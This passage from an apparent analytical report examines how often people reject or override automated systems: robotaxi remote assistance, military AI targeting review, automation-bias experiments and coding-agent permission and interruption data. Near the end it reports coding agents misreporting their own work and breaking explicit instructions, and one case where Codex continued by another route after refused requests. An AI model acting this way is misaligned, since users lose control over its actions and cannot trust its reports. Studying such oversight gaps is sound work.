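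At the same assumed speed, Cruise's cars drove 150 to 200 miles per agent-hour, about half of Waymo's 340. Waymo's cars may need less help per mile, which would fit the company's statement that requests per mile have fallen materially. But its agents may instead work faster or have less idle time, or its cars may drive on easier roads. Cruise's figure of four to five miles also counted sessions that the cars started, so it can't be compared directly with an upper limit on the number of requests that Waymo's staff answer.

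### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can also introduce errors. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

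Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. But the car had correctly stopped, and would presumably have stayed stopped for longer if it hadn't requested help or if the agent had replied more slowly. A log of remote sessions could record this one as a prompt, successful answer, even though the agent was wrong.

Markey's office treats the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent held a U.S. driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the information. The NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause or said what the agent could see.

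The assurance is much stronger for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the car requests help identifying something, its own sensor data is inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The car in Austin could confirm that the road ahead was clear, but not that it was allowed to drive on.

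The car could still weigh the agent's answer against its own estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is 90% sure a school bus has active signals, and that agents answer this question correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, 900 buses have active signals, and agents wrongly say no to 45 of them. The other 100 buses do not, and agents correctly say no to 95 of them. After a "No", there is a 45 in 140 chance, about 32%, that the signals are active. Driving on would be a large risk with children nearby, so the car would do better to ask a second agent or wait for the bus to leave. Waymo has not published how sure the Austin car was, or how its software weighs an agent's answer.

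The NTSB is investigating this case along with other reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin since the school year began. In December 2025, a month before the incident, Waymo had notified NHTSA of a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software update can correct how the car recognises a bus, but it might not help if the car still acts on a wrong answer from a person.

### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

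By October 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA five crashes in which a person was driving one of its robotaxis remotely, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026).

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A barricade at a construction site | About 9 mph |
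| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | About 1 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the first two crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car. In July 2025, the monitor couldn't get the car to proceed and asked for help, and the remote driver then accelerated and steered it into the fence. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that the Houston car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out. In Dallas, the car was wedged between a concrete mixer and the SUV.

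McDee (2026), in *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*, blames transmission delay and the remote driver's limited view. Markey's office cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay was enough to make remote driving dangerous, and Tesla did not give the senator a figure for its own system's delay. At 9 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres in that time, which could matter a great deal beside a barricade. At 0.4 mph it travels about 5 centimetres, so delay alone is a less convincing explanation for the Dallas crash, although even that might matter in such a tight gap. A poor view of the car's sides could explain either crash.

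Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This had to be true, because companies file these reports only after a crash, so takeovers that went well don't appear in them. McDee makes the same observation as Lambert, but acknowledges that no one can calculate a failure rate because Tesla doesn't disclose its total number of remote interventions.

The crash rate when Tesla's staff take the controls depends on how often they do so, and that total is missing. According to an analyst's newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), Tesla's cars drove nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor between late January and September 2026. Three of the five crashes happened in that period. If staff took the controls once every 1,000 miles, they did so about 2,000 times and crashed in 0.15% of cases. If they did so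 once every 100,000 miles, the total was about 20 and they crashed in 15% of cases. The first rate would suggest that a routine manoeuvre occasionally ends in a scrape, and the second that Tesla should stop using the procedure until it is safer.

Motorhead found no case of remote driving among more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. We would expect this if the companies' staff never drive remotely, and it doesn't measure how often they give bad advice. The Austin school bus incident involved no collision, so a search of crash reports would have missed it.

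The count of five took time to emerge because Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential until May 2026. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not mark the driver as remote, and only the written descriptions show that a person was driving.

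## How often do people reject targets proposed by AI?

The Israeli military has described how its officers review targets that software helps them find, and the American commander in the 2026 war with Iran has said that people make the final decisions. Neither account gives the share of proposed targets that people reject. The best substitutes for that figure are the accident record of an older weapon, testimony from intelligence officers, the number of targets struck in a day, and experiments with volunteers who take advice from a machine.

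A published rejection rate would also need to specify whose decisions it counts, because several people usually review a target before anyone strikes it. If an analyst discards half of the software's suggestions, and a senior officer and a commander then approve nearly all the rest, an army could truthfully report a rejection rate of either 50% or almost zero.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

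The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot in time. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in busier skies, where it is much more likely to misidentify something. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

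During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). Hawley counts them among 11 engagements, so about 18% of the shots that went ahead were mistakes. With so few engagements, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 52%. Calculating how often crews vetoed engagements, or what share of mistakes they caught, would also require knowing how many engagements they stopped and how many of those were mistakes.

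Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. After that accident, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made them ready. Patriot then reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. But in automatic mode that order amounted to an approval, and Patriot fired. The ballistic missile was a false track created by radar interference, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

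The officer could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to do so. Hawley thought this was unfair because the Army had taught crews to trust the system without question, in short courses built around rote drills. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same shootdowns as an example of how flaws in software development and procurement contribute to military accidents, which would shift some of the blame to the people who developed and bought the system.

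The standby order shows how a safeguard can fail even when everyone wants it to work. Commanders had added an approval step to a system that still ran on a veto window, and the officer either did not know or had forgotten how the two would interact.

After Patriot shot down an F-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, replaced the veto window with a requirement that units get its specific authorisation before firing, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but it also fired no more missiles. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get such approval, and that it was luck that no more came. The Army later changed its training to teach operators to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

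### Twenty seconds per target

Patriot crews had little time because the weapons they faced were fast. Officers using Lavender, an Israeli intelligence tool, had more time, and the dispute over the tool is about whether they chose not to use that time.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that the AI system Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to check why the system had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One said that the human role was often only that of a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the person was male.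 The officers also knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, such as marking people with a loose connection to a militant group or none.

It is unclear how common the 20-second check was. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up published later that month, attributes it to intelligence officers in general and says many checked only that the target was a man. The original article attributes both details to a single source.

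The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, they described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definition. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion before an operational commander decides whether to strike. The analyst may not rely on Lavender alone, or on Habsora, a related tool that suggests buildings and other objects for investigation.

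These replies mostly describe what the rules require, while the testimony describes what some officers did. Both could be accurate if officers under pressure skipped steps, or if their commanders relaxed the steps for a time. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible, and says the central issue is what happens after the machine's initial analysis. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected would do much to settle the dispute, but the IDF's two statements include neither.

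*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, it attributes the outcome to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. On that view, a 10% error rate is partly a policy choice, because commanders could have demanded more certainty before considering someone a target. That would normally have produced fewer errors and fewer targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, argues that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

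### What a 10% error rate would mean

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 10% of them wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct one. The table compares reviewers who catch 15% of the errors with reviewers who catch 90%.

| | Catch rate 15% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets among 1,000 proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong targets that reviewers reject | 15 | 90 |
| Wrong targets that reviewers approve | 85 | 10 |
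| Rejection rate | 1.5% | 9% |
| Wrong targets per 1,000 approvals | about 86 | about 11 |

The less careful reviewers have the lower rejection rate. A military that published a 1.5% rejection rate as proof that its software was accurate could therefore have approved more than eight times as many wrong targets as one that published 9%. The table counts targets, not deaths. According to Abraham's sources, the army systematically struck people at home, usually at night with their families present, so one wrong approval could kill many people.

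A check limited to the target's sex would probably belong in the left-hand column. It can catch an error only if the system has marked a woman, so every civilian man marked by mistake would pass. If, hypothetically, 15 of 100 wrongly marked people were women, the check would catch at most 15% of the errors, however long the officer spent on it or however well they did it. To catch the other 85, the officer would have to examine the evidence linking each man to a militant group, which the IDF says its analysts must do.

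Several stages of review can help a great deal, but only if each reviewer checks the target afresh. If an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each independently catch half of the errors that reach them, 12 or 13 out of every 100 wrong targets get through. If the officer and the commander simply trust the analyst, 50 get through, although every strike has the same three signatures in both cases.

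### Maven in the war with Iran

The American military's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, built largely by the data company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources on one map and uses AI to label possible targets in satellite and drone images. A user can then select a target, compare ways of striking it and order the strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the AI's labels. As CSIS describes it, Maven therefore has human approval before action.

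Maven also includes language models, and American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude through it during the war. A former Maven technology chief said that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. Such suggestions are harder to review than a label on an image, which an analyst can compare with the picture. To check a claim about intentions, the analyst may have to review much of the intelligence behind it.

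In the first 24 hours of the war, which began at the end of February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the system existed. The pace averages out at one target every 86 seconds, but we can't work out how long people spent reviewing each target without knowing how many reviewers there were and when they did the work. Twenty people working around the clock could have spent about 29 minutes on each target. A single commander who personally approved all 1,000 would have had less than a minute and a half for each, without sleep. Staff may also have prepared and reviewed many of the targets before the war.

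In an earlier exercise, run in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Some of the extra staff in 2003 presumably collected data and moved it between systems, and doing without them need not weaken oversight. But some may also have noticed errors. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. To support the claim about judgement, the Pentagon would have to show that the share of wrong targets did not rise.

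Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said that some processes that had taken hours or days now took seconds. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That rules out a system that fires on its own, but the catch rate could still be 15% or 90%, because a person who approves every proposal is still making the final decision.

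On 28 February, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards base. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) summarises what was known as of 27 March. The Trump administration had at first blamed Iran without providing evidence, and the United States then said it was investigating. The Washington Post had reported that the school was on an American target list. Senate Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped select the school, and nobody had confirmed or ruled that out.

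If American forces struck the school by mistake and a person approved the strike, as Cooper's statement implies, then human review failed whether or not software had proposed the target. Software might still have contributed by putting the school on the target list, or by moving an old human error through the process too quickly for anyone to notice. An investigator would need to know who or what first listed the building, when someone last checked it, and what the person approving the strike could see.

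### Experiments with random or wrong advice

Several researchers have run experiments to measure automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. They know which advice is wrong in an experiment, which is harder in a war because they can't easily plant false targets.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the researchers reminded everyone that a mistake could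 kill children.

When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

The reversal rates include cases in which the first answer was wrong. Participants changed wrong answers more readily than correct ones, so the rate for correct answers alone should be somewhat lower. The fall in accuracy shows that they still abandoned many correct answers. They were less willing to change their minds if they had first identified civilians, which suggests that they took the possibility of killing someone seriously.

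"Overtrust" may be slightly harsh for what these people did. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but they did not know its advice was random, and they never learned whether an answer had been right. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Giving some weight to a second opinion is reasonable in that position. Reviewers of real targets may be in a similar position if the evidence is ambiguous and they rarely hear how their decisions turned out. But they should have more time and other sources to consult, and the researchers say they did not design the task to model military procedure.

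Horowitz and Kahn used a task in which participants could usually check the answers themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

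Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser disagreed about half the time, however good the participant was. Hardly anyone changes an answer the adviser agrees with, so participants would have changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements. This is much closer than 23% to the rates in the drone experiment, and the easier task could explain the modest difference that remains.

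Horowitz and Kahn also found that reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer was often right, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly when practising the task, whose accuracy with AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

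### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the correct answer.

When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The unadjusted rates across all these trials were lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, because the advice was right in many of them. The 8.3% rate would put the cadets' catch rate in the earlier formula at no more than about 92%.

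| Participants | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 135 people in a laboratory (Holbrook and colleagues) | Changed answers, as a share of disagreements | 58.3% |
| 423 people online (Holbrook and colleagues) | Changed answers, as a share of disagreements | 67.3% |
| 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn) | Changed answers, as a share of all advised rounds | 23% |
| 702 young adults from that survey (Kahn and colleagues) | Wrong AI advice followed, easier rounds | 18.2% |
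| 236 West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Wrong AI advice followed, easier rounds | 8.3% |

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told it was thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but their study can't establish this. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets may also have differed from the public before they arrived at West Point. They are not yet officers, and none of them was tired, under fire, or working for a commander who was waiting for the next target.

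Every participant in these experiments also gave an answer before receiving any advice. An analyst who starts from a name or building suggested by software has no first answer to defend, so the same cadets could achieve well below 92% as reviewers. An army could copy this part of the design by having analysts assess a sample of targets without seeing the software's results. Where the two differed, someone could investigate which was right.

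When the AI was right, the cadets failed to follow its advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%, although some of them may simply have been confident in their own answer. Needlessly rejecting an attack proposed by software usually means that a lawful target survives, but the result can be far worse when the software has identified something as civilian. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, and the crew rejected what it showed them.

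## How often do users stop or refuse AI agents?

Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, and they interrupt 5% to 9% of turns. None of the robotaxi companies or armed forces described so far has published comparable figures. The Claude Code figures cover only one product, which people use mostly for programming, and many of them depend on labels that Anthropic's own model assigned. Independent researchers have since collected logs from several coding agents. Their results support some of Anthropic's findings and conflict with at least one.

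### Where a user can step in

In each turn of a coding agent's work, the user makes a request, such as "fix the login page", and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions per turn. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

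In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but not before it reads one. It can also write a plan for a larger task and wait for the user to approve it. The user can interrupt at any time while the agent is working, so the whole turn serves as a veto window. Users can also set standing rules that exempt certain commands, or bypass permission checks altogether. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission requests with an automatic check by default, so the figures below mostly describe behavior before that change.

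### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic used a tool that analyses conversations without showing them to staff. Claude judged how complex each task was and why people interrupted. To see how habits change with experience, the researchers compared users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

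That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same data. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings steer newcomers towards approving each action. Experienced users may also have been different from the start. Someone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five sessions a day, which few casual users would do. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that people catch a larger share of mistakes. If they stop checking actions beforehand, more mistakes are left for them to interrupt.

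At four turns per session, new users interrupt about once every five sessions and experienced users about once every three. Anthropic's own staff intervened far more often, averaging 3.3 times per session even after the decline described earlier. Either their sessions were much longer or that count includes more than interruptions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The February study also looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. For the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

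### What makes people interrupt

The table compares the most common reasons users interrupt Claude Code with its reasons for stopping by itself in 500,000 completed turns.

| Why people interrupted Claude Code | Share | Why Claude Code stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
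| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| They had changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The last three reasons for interrupting make up 19% of the total. Under the earlier formula, most of these interruptions would count as vetoes of acceptable actions, although the user was not wrong to stop the agent.

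People seem to interrupt agents less often over danger than over other mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about what makes them intervene. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, perhaps because such commands are rare or because people don't notice them.

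Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer pushed back against the agent, and found 16,118. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these cases, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% (for example, by claiming success too early), and produced faulty code in 18%. Some cases fell into more than one category. Two experts checked 200 of the cases and judged 93% to be genuine.

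### Does the agent ask more often than people interrupt?

Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also found that as tasks get harder, the agent's questions increase faster than user interruptions and outnumber them.

An independent dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), shows the opposite pattern. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers used eight agents, but Claude Code accounts for 69% of the sessions. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but the agent asked for clarification in only about 3%.

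The two studies probably count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count a question only when Claude Code used its built-in tool for asking users questions. Anthropic had a model read completed turns and judge why the agent had stopped, so a question at the end of an ordinary reply could count too. The tasks and users also differ. To settle the matter, someone would have to apply one definition to both sets of logs. For now, Anthropic's finding that harder tasks produce more questions is more reliable than its finding that questions outnumber interruptions.

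### Permission requests and the rules that remove them

The 97% approval rate comes from the announcement in which Anthropic argued for replacing manual requests, so the company had an interest in showing that people approve too readily. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate. If both articles counted in the same way, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Standing rules remove routine requests, which should, if anything, have raised the refusal rate, so the fall more likely reflects better commands, less attention or a different mix of users.

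The 3% also excludes actions the agent took without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so the user has no requests to refuse. By June 2026, 62% of users had used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Many standing rules are nearly as permissive as a bypass. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, including 5% who let any shell command run and another 43% who had rules for interpreters, such as one allowing every command that starts with "python". An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so an agent with that permission could delete a folder through Python without asking, even though the user may think the rule only lets it run tests.

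Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had allowed its coding agent, Codex, to run every command beginning with "python". Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands freely, and it needs approval only to go beyond those limits. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

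Their article also shows how much a sandbox can reduce the number of approval requests. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. If people refused 3% of those 720, as Claude Code users do, they would veto about 22 actions, or 0.2% of the total. The actual refusal rate is unknown. OpenAI's published approval rate of about 99% is for an automatic reviewer, and OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, do not appear to have published how often people refuse permission requests.

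People say they would refuse certain kinds of request. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said the same about full administrator rights, while 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. The 3% average may therefore combine a near-zero refusal rate for routine commands with a much higher rate for a few sensitive ones. Anthropic has not published refusal rates by type of command, which would be more useful than the average.

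### Why users reject 39% of plans but 3% of requests

The simplest explanation is that a plan contains many decisions and a permission request usually contains one. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual decisions and rejects any plan with at least one objectionable decision in it. For a plan with n independent decisions, the chance of rejection is:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 decisions this comes to 39%. Real decisions aren't independent or equally important, and a user may accept a plan despite a small flaw. Still, the calculation shows that the gap could arise even if people examined every command as carefully as every line of a plan, so the two percentages alone aren't enough to show that people pay more attention to plans.

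However, users have more say in plans. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who wants a new login page probably knows whether it should support passwords, but may have no view on which command should install the software for it.

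Rejecting a plan is also an effective way to change direction, because the agent hasn't started work and can revise the plan. Refusing a single command may not change the agent's direction. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking for permission but continued by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. With that option, users might refuse requests in some cases where they now reject a plan or interrupt the agent.

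In SWE-chat's logs, people often seem to use the plan stage in this way. Presenting a plan makes up 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it is the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. These figures can also be used to roughly check Anthropic's 39%. If Claude Code's share of the 229,000 turns is the same as its share of sessions, users interrupted about 7,100 of its turns, and about 1,050 of those ended on a plan, so users turned down roughly 35% of the dataset's 2,966 plans. This estimate depends heavily on Claude Code's true share of turns, and would be about 51% if all the turns were Claude Code's, but a high rejection rate for plans does not seem to be unique to Anthropic's data.

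Readability may matter too. A plan is usually in ordinary language, but even programmers can find a shell command hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve certain sensitive actions without close review, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Seeing exactly what would change may have helped them, although cautious people may simply do both. Careful review of code in general had no clear link to closer review of actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

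Higher stakes are a less convincing explanation. A poor plan can waste an hour, but a bad command can destroy data, so people who responded mainly to the stakes would be very good at catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, people caught only 13.6% of the planted commands. Most ordinary commands are harmless, which helps explain why people refuse so few, but not why they miss the harmful ones.

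An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some users a plan and others a permission request with the same flaw, such as deleting the wrong folder. If users caught the flaw more often in the plan, that would mean they pay more attention to plans or understand them more easily. Equal catch rates would mean that the gap between 39% and 3% mostly reflects a difference in how many flaws plans and permission requests contain.

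### Refusals after the work is done

Users often let the agent finish and object afterwards. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back on what the agent had just done in about 46% of prompts in Claude Code sessions, about ten times the interruption rate. They did so by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model labelled the prompts, and in a test on 100 prompts it agreed with the researchers 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Much of the pushback is correction rather than veto, such as mentioning a feature the agent had overlooked.

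Some users object without telling the agent. In SWE-chat sessions where an agent wrote at least some of the final code, 59% of the agent-written code survived into the saved version of the project, and people deleted about 30%. A user who deletes a function rejects the agent's work as much as one who asks for a new function, but the deletion doesn't appear in the conversation. Tang and colleagues excluded these silent rejections from their study because they could not observe them.

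The most complete refusals are probably missing from SWE-chat. Developers publish a session when they save the resulting work, so if someone gives up and discards everything, the log may never reach the dataset. The sample is also unusual because all of it comes from public projects, and about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

Cursor reports on a later step, the pull request, in which an agent proposes adding finished changes to a project. According to Cursor's *Insights Lab*, between 59% and 67% of its cloud agents' pull requests were merged, or added to the project, in the June 2026 data. The share that didn't merge is not a veto rate, because some of those pull requests may have been duplicates or still waiting for review. It also can't be compared with the 3% for permission requests, since a single pull request may contain the results of hundreds of actions.

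### Interventions in web browsing

Far less evidence exists outside programming. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with an agent that operates a web browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the other ten. They could pause the agent at any point, do some steps themselves and then give control back.

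On the shared tasks, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps, or about 18%. On tasks they had chosen, they took 0.9 of 7.0 steps, or about 13%. Totals elsewhere in the paper would put the human share at about 35%, so the exact level is uncertain. These figures can't be compared with Claude Code's interruption rate, because a single takeover can involve many steps.

Participants said they stepped in for three main reasons: the agent had made a mistake or got stuck in a loop, it had ignored or never known about a preference, or the website was too difficult for it. The second reason resembles programmers' complaints. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might realise they wanted a different brand only when the agent picked one. Users who step in for the third reason, such as to solve a captcha, are helping the agent rather than vetoing its actions. A browsing agent could therefore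 have a high intervention rate mainly because websites try to block automated visitors.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups. Some rarely intervened, some often did, some stepped in briefly and then handed back control, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. The researchers chose the number of groups in advance and had only 20 participants, so the number four means little. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives stronger evidence that supervisors differ. Developers rated how much independence they gave their agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in these ratings, compared with only 2% for differences between activities. A company's average veto rate could therefore change considerably when different people start using its agent, even if the agent and the tasks stay the same.

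## How well do people watch a system that rarely needs them?

People are poor at watching for rare failures. In laboratory tests, they start to miss more signals within half an hour. Safety drivers now wait much longer than that between takeovers. Waymo's test cars averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement in 2025, which would take about 960 hours at an average of 20 mph, or 24 full-time weeks. Safety drivers also get no prompts to check the road, unlike programmers supervising a coding agent, who get permission requests.

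By contrast, Tesla drivers whose cars met a difficult situation about every 13 miles seem to have responded well. Perhaps frequent trouble keeps people alert. If so, their attention may get worse as the systems improve.

### Mackworth's clock

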